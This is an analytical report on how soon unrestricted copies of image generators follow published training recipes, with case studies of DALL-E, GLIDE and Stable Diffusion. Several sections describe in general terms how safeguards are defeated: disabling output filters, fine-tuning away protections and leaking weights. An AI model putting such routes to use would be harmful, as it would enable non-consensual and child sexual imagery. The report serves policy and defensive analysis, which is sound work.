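# Preventing unrestricted copies of AI image generators once the training recipe is known

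## What a training recipe contains and what counts as an unrestricted copy

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, such as "a red bicycle leaning against a church". Image generators first produced convincing photographic pictures on a large scale in 2022, starting with DALL-E 2 from the American company OpenAI. DALL-E 2 is a closed model because OpenAI kept it on its own servers. Other developers release open-weight models, which let anyone download the weights (the numbers set during training), run the model at home and change it.

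Developers of closed models usually block certain pictures, above all sexual images of real people made without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) and sexual imagery of children (child sexual abuse material, or CSAM). These blocks lose much of their value once an equally capable model exists without them. When a developer explains how it trained its model, others can more easily train a similar one and may leave out the blocks. How long the training takes them depends on what they have to build.

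### Learning to remove noise

Most image generators are diffusion models: they learn to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training procedure on which later work builds. Take a picture x_0 from the training set, with its pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000. Draw random noise ε, one number per pixel value, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then mix the two:

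x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so a low t gives a slightly grainy picture and a t near 1,000 gives static. The neural network, written ε_θ (θ stands for its weights), receives the noisy picture, the step number and, in an image generator, the caption c. It has to guess the noise. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

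E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

or in words: the squared difference between the true noise and the guess, added up over the pixels and averaged over many pictures, steps and draws of noise. After each batch of pictures the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a picture has two pixels with values 0.6 and −0.5, and ᾱ_t is 0.64, which the schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches at around step 200. The picture then gets a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. If the noise is 0.5 and −1.0, the noisy pixels are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78 and 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−1.0) = −1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.3 and −0.9, it is off by 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean picture. For the first pixel, whose true value is 0.6, the estimate is (0.78 − 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.75.

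To make a new picture, the software starts from random noise and runs the trained network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 passes. Recent models need far fewer, partly because many use flow matching, a variant that learns a straighter path from noise to image (University of Virginia course guide, 2026).

A second neural network, the text encoder, turns the caption's words into lists of numbers. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues fed those numbers into the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the picture draw on the relevant words.

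Models trained in this way follow their captions rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap remedy. During training, the developer blanks out some of the captions, so that the same network learns to guess the noise both with a caption and without one (∅). During generation, the software exaggerates the difference between the two guesses by a factor s:

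guided guess = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

If the network guesses 0.2 without the caption and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale of s = 3 gives 0.5. Guidance makes the pictures less varied but much better. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare pictures in pairs and turned the votes into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. Guidance raised the rating for photorealism from −88.6 to 82.7, equivalent to winning about 73% of direct comparisons with unguided pictures. An idea like this takes a few lines of code, and nobody can withdraw it after publication.

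Training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, according to Rombach and colleagues. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers (its latent) and reconstructs the picture from it, and then trained the diffusion model on these grids. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with one sixty-fourth as many positions. The loss stays the same, with the noisy latent z_t in place of x_t. For the transformer networks now in common use, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, describe the computation needed for training as proportional to the number of pictures processed, times the number of weights, times the number of patches per picture. A smaller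 grid has fewer patches, so training on it takes less computation.

### What developers publish and what they keep back

A training recipe is the information that someone would need to train a comparable model. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026), in *Lens*, disclosed an unusually large share of one:

- The architecture is a denoising network with 3.8 billion weights.
- The data are 800 million captioned images: public photographs, public synthetic pictures, private material such as posters and slides, and artificially rendered text.
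- Preparation took nine cleaning steps, among them the removal of sexual and other unsafe images, blurry images and near-duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote a new caption for every image, 109 words long on average.
- Computing came to 192,000 hours on A100 processors. The team trained on 128 of them, which works out at about two months of continuous running.
- Final tuning used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes pictures, receives scores for them and shifts towards what scores well. It drew on a set of about 8,000 prompts.

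The Microsoft team took its text encoder from GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model, and its autoencoder from FLUX.2, a family of image generators by Black Forest Labs. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also used the FLUX.2 autoencoder in *i1*, with a text encoder from another source. A newcomer in 2026 can therefore download two of the three networks and train only the denoiser.

Most developers disclose less. Zeng and colleagues complain that the leading open-weight models come without their training data, the full recipe or the experiments that would show which choices mattered. FLUX.2's weights, for example, are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources, training code or paper. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) describes "a proprietary mix" of text and images and lists broad types of source without naming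 a dataset: data acquired privately from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, usage data, synthetic data and data the company generated itself.

| Part of the recipe | *Lens* | i1, by Zeng and colleagues | FLUX.2, by Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | Full description and code | Downloadable weights, no paper |
| Images | Four kinds of source, one private | Public datasets, all named | Broad kinds of source, no named datasets |
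| Preparation and captions | Every cleaning step, name of the captioning model | The whole pipeline | A general mention of filtering and deduplication |
| Computing | Processor type, number and hours | Setup in an appendix | No hardware information |
| Final tuning | Method and size of the prompt set | No reinforcement learning | No full account |

Developers usually publish a model's architecture, often publish its training settings and the computing used, and seldom release the training images. They publish failed experiments least often, and repeating those takes a lot of computing. Zeng and colleagues used over 700,000 hours on Google's TPU processors to run more than 300 controlled experiments and find out which choices were worth making.

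Keeping the training images secret may be a weaker obstacle than it looks. When Zeng and colleagues cut their training set from 88.1 million distinct images to 4.4 million and repeated each image more often, the score on a test of how well pictures match detailed prompts fell only from 85.56 to 84.67. They tested this at low resolution with automatic scoring, so it may not hold for a polished product. Captions are not much of a barrier either. *GPIC* (2026) used a freely available model to caption an open collection of 100 million images in about 1,500 hours on H100 processors.

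### Where the safeguards sit

A content safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing prohibited images. Developers can filter the training data, change the model's weights after training, or check prompts and images in the service around the model. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports doing all three. It filters known CSAM out of its data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that works against online abuse. It also fine-tunes its finished models to suppress certain concepts, and supplies filters with its open-weight models under a licence that requires their use. Closed services rely more on checks. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitoring model that examines the input text and images, then the finished image, and can block either.

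Service checks stop working once the weights are public because they are programs separate from the model. Users cannot change them on the developer's server, but can choose not to run them on a home computer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. There is more disagreement about licences. Black Forest Labs describes its own as enforceable, whereas *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) considers usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Both may be right about different users, since a licence is easier to enforce against a company that sells access to the model, and has a name and address, than against an anonymous person at home.

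Data filtering and changes to the weights both shape the file that people download, so their effects can persist after release. A model trained without sexual images has had little chance to learn what they look like, while one that learned the concept and was later corrected may still retain much of it. This kind of correction is usually called *concept erasure*. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a recent method, trains the model to produce the same result at each denoising step for a prohibited description as it would for a safe one.

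Neither kind of protection is permanent. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. Inventors of training methods meant to resist fine-tuning often report that their protections survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but in tests by outsiders, the best have lasted several hundred steps. Most of that evidence comes from language models, and image generators may behave differently.

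According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), filtering looks more durable than later correction. Fine-tuning can still weaken it, even by accident. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a filtered image generator on entirely harmless pictures, and unsafe outputs rose by 8.7 percentage points. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of technical knowledge, but seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It is not obvious whether nudity is more like technical knowledge or toxic language in this respect.

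### Four routes to an unrestricted copy

An unrestricted copy is a model of comparable ability that outsiders can run without effective content safeguards. A filter that the user can switch off does not count as effective. The copy need not share any code, data or weights with the older model. An unrestricted copy can appear in four ways.

One route to an unrestricted copy is retraining, in which someone reads how the original developer trained the model and repeats the process. This takes data, processors and skilled people. It is the only route that the developer directly obstructs by keeping its methods secret.

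In *a rival's independent release*, another developer reaches similar ability by its own method and publishes the weights. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed. That work led to Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model released 138 days after DALL-E 2, so greater secrecy at OpenAI would probably have changed little.

Someone can make an unrestricted copy by fine-tuning away the safeguards of an open-weight model and sharing the result. This costs far less than training a new model because the developer has already paid for the expensive training. This route also has the clearest record of harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. How easy this route is depends on the developer that released the weights and the sites that host altered versions.

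An employee or an intruder can leak a closed model's weights by copying them, without needing the recipe or any training. The service checks stay on the developer's server, so if they were the only safeguard, the stolen copy is unrestricted. Information security is the main defence, but data filtering also helps because the stolen model hasn't learned from the data that was removed.

Routes can also combine. A rival may release a model with working safeguards, and someone else may remove them a month later. The unrestricted copy then dates from the modified version.

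### Measuring the reproduction gap

The reproduction gap is the number of days from the first public showing of a capable closed model to the public release of the first unrestricted copy. The first showing could mean the announcement, the technical paper or the day ordinary people gained access, and these can be months apart. The end date depends on how strictly one judges whether a copy is comparable to the closed model. A strict reader may count only a model built by the same method, while others may accept any model whose pictures are as good. Someone concerned with victims will use the date when a model became good enough to cause harm.

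The date of the first unrestricted copy depends on what counts as a copy. Suppose a company announces a closed model on day 0, publishes a paper on day 30 and opens the service to everyone on day 180. A cruder open model, good enough for abuse, appears on day 140. One that matches the closed model's quality follows on day 300, and a faithful reconstruction of the method on day 420. None of the three has effective safeguards.

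| Counting from | Good enough to cause harm | Same quality | Same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (day 0) | 140 days | 300 days | 420 days |
| Paper (day 30) | 110 days | 270 days | 390 days |
| Public access (day 180) | −40 days | 120 days | 240 days |

The same events give gaps ranging from 420 days to below zero, depending on the start and end points chosen. A negative gap means the abusable model was out before the public could use the original. The announcement is the best starting point for most purposes, because from that day rivals know such a model can be built and governments have been warned. As an end point, "same quality" fits the definition of an unrestricted copy most closely. "Same method" is mainly useful for judging whether publishing the recipe made a difference.

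Even "same quality" depends on who is judging. OpenAI announced the image generator in its GPT-4o model on 25 March 2025, in the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Zeng and colleagues released i1 some fifteen months later, and on a test of long written passages inside pictures it scored 0.922, against 0.956 for GPT Image 1, OpenAI's version for programmers. On the detailed-prompt test i1 was ahead, 86.73 to 85.15. By those figures i1 had roughly caught up. Yet Zeng and colleagues say themselves that its pictures still look noticeably worse than those of the leading open-weight models. (The comparison concerns ability only; it does not settle whether i1 counts as unrestricted.)

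The harm date can also fall after the quality date, unlike in the invented timetable. Kamachee and colleagues report that early sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion largely targeted celebrities. Abuse of private individuals spread over the following months, as other people built tools that made the model easy to use and to adapt to a particular face. A school planning its preparations should therefore count to the arrival of those tools, rather than to the model's release, which is the relevant date for a film star's lawyer.

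Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that the most capable open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, but it compares general ability and doesn't account for safeguards. A gap in days also doesn't measure effort, because a rival that was halfway through its own project on the day of the announcement will produce a short gap without having copied anything.

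## GLIDE in 2021: a published method and a deliberately limited model

OpenAI announced its first image generator, DALL-E, on 5 January 2021, fifteen months before DALL-E 2. DALL-E worked like a language model, which writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and did not use diffusion. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a compressor that turns a 256-by-256-pixel picture into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. They then trained a transformer with 12 billion weights on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet. The transformer received the caption's tokens followed by the picture's, and learned to predict each token from those before it. Given only a caption, it could then produce all 1,024 picture tokens, which the compressor turned back into pixels.

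Rivals could also learn from the paper about a training problem and how to fix it. To save memory, the team stored most numbers in 16 bits. In models with more than a billion weights, this rounded tiny but necessary values down to zero and made training unstable. Ramesh and colleagues call solving this problem the most challenging part of the project and describe their fix in detail.

OpenAI kept the transformer private. Its public code, *DALL-E*, covers only the compressor. In its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI promised to study the model's effects on society but gave no reason for withholding it.

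### The first imitations of DALL-E

Outsiders had something similar within months. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needed no new training and had been public since April 2021. It combined two networks that anyone could download: VQGAN, which produces pictures, and OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a text. The software keeps adjusting the picture until the score is high. People used it mostly for art, since the pictures seldom looked like photographs.

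A much larger effort came from China. In *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer with 4 billion weights on 30 million captioned pictures, using 512 V100 processors. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, dates the project's code repository to 25 May 2021, 140 days after OpenAI's announcement, though the weights may have been released later. Ding and colleagues compared CogView with OpenAI's DALL-E by FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better). CogView scored 27.1 and DALL-E 27.5. When all the pictures were slightly blurred, CogView scored 13.9 and DALL-E 45.5. One explanation they offer is that DALL-E had learned from many cartoons and computer renderings, whereas the test used photographs, so the scores don't prove that CogView was the better model. They also say the two teams had the same idea independently.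 If so, CogView was a rival's model, and greater secrecy at OpenAI would not have prevented its release.

DALL-E mini, by contrast, was an open attempt to reproduce OpenAI's results. Dayma, Patil and colleagues (2021) released it on 29 July, 205 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E. According to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, they trained 0.4 billion weights on about 15 million captioned pictures in three days, using a single machine with Google's TPU processors. Renting the machine would have cost less than $200 for that run and about $1,000 more for experiments. The team avoided most of the work by starting from networks that others had already trained.

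DALL-E mini's pictures were much worse than DALL-E's. Faces came out wrong even after the team spent another 20 hours training the compressor on them, so the model would have been little use for faking a photograph of a real person. Dayma came to see this as an advantage, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*. The public did not mind the poor quality either, and DALL-E mini became an internet craze in 2022, while most people were still waiting for access to DALL-E 2.

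By November 2021 the Russian bank Sber had published code for its own version of DALL-E. Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)* has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 120 million captioned pictures. In Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, a developer of the model says Sber released it openly to encourage others to do the same.

The reproduction gap for DALL-E was around 140 days if CogView counts as its equal. The cheap copy took longer and failed at faces, which matter most for abuse of real people.

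### What OpenAI released of GLIDE

In December 2021 OpenAI published GLIDE, a diffusion model, and this time explained why it was withholding the full model. In the full version, a denoising network with 3.5 billion weights makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and a second network with 1.5 billion weights enlarges it to 256 by 256. Nichol and colleagues trained it on DALL-E's data with about the same amount of computing. Human judges preferred its pictures to DALL-E's 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% of the time for matching the caption, even though CLIP had picked out DALL-E's best attempts and not GLIDE's.

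The paper covers most of the recipe: the architecture, the number of training steps, the number of pictures per step and the share of captions to blank out (20%). It also shows that GLIDE trained stably in 16-bit numbers with ordinary methods, which may have been more useful to a rival than any of these settings. The DALL-E team had worked hard to make 16-bit training stable, and readers now knew that using diffusion was a way to avoid that problem.

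Nichol and colleagues wrote that releasing the full model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing deepfakes. They therefore trained a smaller model for release, called GLIDE (filtered).

| | Full GLIDE | GLIDE (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main network | 3.5 billion weights | 300 million weights |
| Training data | DALL-E's 250 million captioned pictures | About 67 million captioned pictures, filtered |
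| Training settings | Published | Published |
| Weights | Private | Free to download |

The filtering started from several hundred million pictures. To find those with people, the team labelled several thousand examples by hand and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's description of each picture. An early version missed people who were in poor light or partly hidden, and a more detailed version of CLIP fixed the cases the team had noticed. They set the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people, accepting that it would also throw out harmless ones. A similar classifier removed pictures of violent objects, and the classifier for hate symbols covered only the swastika and the Confederate flag.

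The team checked the people filter on 1,024 new pictures and found no people in those it had passed. That is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would leave some 200,000 pictures with people in them out of 67 million.

### How well the limits held

Nichol and colleagues then red-teamed the limited model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. None of their adversarial prompts produced a recognisable human. The model could still fill in an erased part of an existing photograph, which they named as a remaining risk. Filtering the training pictures does not control which photographs a user supplies.

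The filtering also made the limited model worse at drawing an orange triangle or a recycling symbol, though no one had filtered out either. The team suspected that the smaller training set was the cause.

To see what size alone was worth, they trained another model with 300 million weights on the full, unfiltered data. Judges compared it with the large one, and the team converted the votes into Elo ratings:

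| Model | Guidance | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | No | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million weights | Yes | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion weights | No | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion weights | Yes | 133.0 | 140.5 |

With guidance on both sides, the large model leads by 105 points for photorealism, a clear but not decisive advantage that means it would win about 65% of direct comparisons. The small model with guidance also beats the large one without it, by 52 points. The guidance method that OpenAI released therefore improved photorealism more than the roughly twelvefold increase in size that it withheld. These ratings are for the unfiltered small model, not GLIDE (filtered), which was the same size but trained on different data. In the sample pictures, GLIDE (filtered) was noticeably worse than the unfiltered small model at unusual combinations,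 such as a hedgehog using a calculator.

In the most revealing test, Nichol and colleagues put the limited model into a public program that uses CLIP to steer a diffusion model. Together the two networks produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, because filtering GLIDE's training data did not remove what the public CLIP had learned from unfiltered data. But when the team ran the same program with an older public diffusion model, the pictures were about as good and often more recognisable. Releasing GLIDE (filtered) thus added little to what people could already do, at least on the prompts tested.

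The limits applied only to the file as OpenAI released it. LAION, a non-profit that assembles open image collections, later fine-tuned the model on millions of public pictures, using computing power donated by the company Stability AI. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model could draw people.

### Does publishing a method help abusers or defenders more?

OpenAI had already faced this question in 2019, when it delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2. Critics of the delay drew a comparison with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after giving the maker time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that the comparison holds for AI.

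They first argue that a publication does extra harm only if attackers would not have found the knowledge anyway and can use it. It therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the idea but not to discover it. The zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps strong laboratories, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford the training.

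Publishing a flaw helps defenders more when a fix exists and can spread easily. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in building locks that a researcher published in 2003, which let someone with an ordinary key work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in voices they know. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave aside the other benefits of open science, which may outweigh the harm.

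Sexual deepfakes fit this argument even better than fraud does. A detector can protect a company from a fake voice if the company can afford to run it on every call. But a fake nude can humiliate a pupil even when the whole school knows it is fake, so better detection solves only part of the problem.

There are two arguments for openness. The first is that secrecy does not stop determined people. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 to make this point. The developers of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, also argued that attackers would build such models regardless, and that defenders needed one to study. The second argument concerns trust. Crowson and colleagues, who asked to examine DALL-E and the full GLIDE and were refused, object that outsiders had only the word of OpenAI's employees that these models existed and performed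 as described.

GLIDE supports the first part, at least for the method. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in the same month, and Nichol and colleagues mention another team that was training diffusion models on captions at the same time. If OpenAI had withheld the paper, the idea would probably have spread only slightly later. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard such reasoning and ask instead what rule they would like the whole field to follow. That is sensible for a field deciding on its norms, but less useful to a government that wants to know how long one company's silence will delay others.

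Training the full GLIDE model took about as much computing as training DALL-E, so companies and well-funded laboratories could reproduce it, but a malicious individual could not. By publishing the method and withholding the full model's weights, OpenAI helped the companies and laboratories while giving such individuals very little. But one of those laboratories may build its own model and release the weights, which would make them available to malicious individuals too. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipate this problem, warning that a publication often leads to further work that makes misuse easier.

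Defenders gained little from the GLIDE paper. Other developers could copy its filtering method, and attentive readers could see that photographic fakes were coming, but schools and police forces had no use for the training settings.

The complaint about trust is harder to dismiss, and Crowson and colleagues' own experiment illustrates it. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched twelve prompts. *VQGAN-CLIP* averaged 4.6, while two versions of the released GLIDE averaged 3.3 and 2.3. Both versions were the small, filtered model, the only one they could get. One prompt they discuss is a child's drawing of a baseball game, and OpenAI had tried to remove every picture of a person from that model's training data. We can learn almost nothing about the full GLIDE from these scores. OpenAI could have answered the complaint by letting outside researchers test the large model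 on OpenAI's servers, without giving anyone else the weights.

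## From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion in 2022: a gap of 138 days

In February 2022, before announcing its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). They advised OpenAI to begin with trusted users only, and at first about 400 people had access, including OpenAI's staff. By the end of August, anyone with a good home graphics card could run a rival model, Stable Diffusion, and turn off its image filter.

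### The sequence of releases

*Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), in Fortune, reported the announcement of DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, who criticised the release later that year, date the technical paper to 13 April. But TechRadar's report on the announcement, *OpenAI's new DALL.E model turns your words into pieces of art*, already mentions an accompanying paper, so 13 April is probably the day the paper reached a public archive.

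The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the paper to March. This is probably a clerical error, because other entries are also a month early. The timeline dates the first DALL-E to December 2020 instead of January 2021, and the admission of 1,000 new users a week to April, although OpenAI announced that step on 18 May in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

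Stable Diffusion came out in stages. The startup Stability AI announced on 10 August that about 1,000 researchers would receive the weights, according to ActuIA, a French news site. Applicants had to give an email address and a reason for applying. Somebody leaked the weights a few days before the public release, probably on 19 August. The official release was on 22 August, as Willison (2022) confirms in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

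| Event in 2022 | Date | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 | 6 April | 0 |
| Its paper reaches a public archive | 13 April | 7 |
| OpenAI starts admitting up to 1,000 people a week | 18 May | 42 |
| Stability AI offers the weights to researchers | 10 August | 126 |
| Somebody leaks the weights | About 19 August | About 135 |
| Stability AI releases the weights to everyone | 22 August | 138 |
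| OpenAI drops the waiting list | Late September | About 175 |

The 138 days run from April 6 to August 22, 2022. Counting from the DALL-E 2 paper instead gives 131 days. Stable Diffusion was released about five weeks before OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone.

All these counts assume that Stable Diffusion was as good as DALL-E 2. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew call the two comparable but cite no test. Both models struggled to produce legible writing and to place a red cube on top of a blue object. But DALL-E 2 made images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Stable Diffusion's were 512 by 512, and Stable Diffusion's developers warned that it might not draw faces and people properly. Someone who requires equal quality could reasonably add some months to the counts.

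### How OpenAI protected DALL-E 2

Users had to register and explain why they wanted access. OpenAI blocked prompts with explicit content or the names of famous people, checked the finished pictures and suspended users who entered too many suspicious prompts. Some restrictions had reasons other than safety. Michigan Public (2022) reported that company officials also feared for their servers if too many people used the model at once.

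These measures seem to have worked. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures, and had seen posts by users who had tried and failed. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from critics of the company.

Most of these checks ran on OpenAI's servers, but the data filter shaped the model's weights. OpenAI described the filter in a post on DALL-E 2's training data. The company had removed every picture of a person that it could find from the training data for GLIDE (filtered). It removed only sexual images and graphic violence from DALL-E 2's data, so DALL-E 2 could still learn to draw people.

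Staff first defined the two categories and collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. Classifiers trained on so few examples make many mistakes, so the team needed more pictures worth labelling by hand. To reduce false alarms, they made each classifier sensitive enough to flag nearly every picture in its category, then had people check what it flagged. Most of those pictures were harmless, so the labellers also saw fewer unpleasant images.

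This could not reveal the pictures a classifier had missed. To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled pictures, and noted which known explicit or violent pictures the versions tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label those too. On OpenAI's computing cluster, this took minutes instead of hours or days.

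For the final pass, as with GLIDE, OpenAI set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little. They discarded roughly 5% of the collection, and most of that 5% broke no rule. OpenAI reasoned that it could always fine-tune a model to learn more, but that making it forget something is much harder.

OpenAI tested the filter by training two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or violent pictures, the filtered model generally produced less of this content. OpenAI gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

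### How the filter removed women, and how OpenAI corrected it

The test also showed that the unfiltered model drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the filtered model drew almost only men. To investigate this side effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filter had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% but "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the collection showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

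If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would now appear 86 times for every 94 appearances of "man". That shift seems too small to make nearly all the chief executives male. The filter may have removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than it did on average, or guidance, which makes pictures less varied, may have exaggerated the imbalance.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence on the training loss. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers from both. Each picture in the filtered collection then received the weight

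w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

OpenAI's example is a collection that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. A dog picture is now more likely to have come from the unfiltered collection, where dogs make up half the pictures, than from the filtered one, where they make up a third. The classifier should assign these two possibilities probabilities of 60% and 40%, which gives each dog picture a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat picture a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original balance.

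This works only if the classifier is not too good. A perfect one would recognise which pictures the filter had removed and give all the remaining pictures the same weight, which would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could recognise only broad kinds of picture.

After the correction, both "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original frequency. The deleted pictures stay out of the training data, but the method gives extra weight to remaining pictures that resemble them, some of which may be borderline cases. OpenAI's post reports no test of whether this made explicit output more likely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says the company loosened the broad filters for its next model, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

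OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the collection. Earlier models had reproduced a few hundred training pictures when given 50,000 captions from the training set. OpenAI found no copies from the new model, trained after the removal, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures. Removing near-duplicates protects people whose photographs are in the training set.

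### What Stability AI released

Stability AI released the whole model. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. One is a licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial use and makes users responsible for ethical and legal use. The other is a classifier that checks finished pictures. It was on by default, but Stability AI told users they could readily adjust it. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew add that it did not work very well and that users could simply disable it.

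| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images in the training data | OpenAI's classifiers removed what they could find | Adult material remained |
| Near-duplicates | Removed | Not removed |
| Finished pictures | Checks on OpenAI's servers | A checker that users could disable |
| Rules for users | Terms of use, with suspension for suspicious prompts | A licence that travels with the file |
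| Access | Waiting list until late September | Anyone, from 22 August |

The developers knew that the training data contained adult material. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the university group behind the method, warns of this and calls the image collection "not fit for product use" without further safety measures. The card also lists forbidden uses, which Rombach and Esser took from the card for DALL-E mini, a model that could barely draw a face. The list rules out impersonating people without their consent, but on sexual content it mentions only the consent of "the people who might see it", not that of the person pictured.

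On 18 August, before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* relayed a warning that freely available components would let bad actors train the system further on objectionable material. The weights are a few gigabytes, and the released version needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers had.

Stable Diffusion met the definition of an unrestricted copy from its first day, because users could bypass the checker without altering the weights. By autumn, Reddit had closed several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate media.

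### What it took to build

Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work. Both had developed latent diffusion, the method of training on compressed pictures, and had already released models that used it. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company's staff and the volunteer communities LAION and EleutherAI helped them. LAION also supplied the pictures, from its public collection LAION-5B.

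CompVis puts the training at 150,000 processor-hours on A100s. The team used 256 processors, so the run would have taken 24 days without interruption, which is consistent with Stability AI's statement that the training took place "over the last month". The run used about a sixteenth of the 4,000 A100s in Stability AI's cluster. At an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour, it would have cost $600,000.

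The team first trained the network for 237,000 steps on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, then for 194,000 steps at 512 by 512. They trained it for another 515,000 steps on pictures that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive, and for 225,000 more on a similar selection to produce the public version. At 2,048 pictures per step, training used about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats.

Latent diffusion reduces the computing needed per picture, but training Stable Diffusion took far more in total than the models that Rombach and colleagues had criticised for needing too much. The most demanding of those took 1,000 days, or 24,000 hours, on one V100 processor, while Stable Diffusion took more than six times as many hours on a faster processor. Producing Stable Diffusion therefore required both the method, published in December 2021, and someone to pay for training at this scale.

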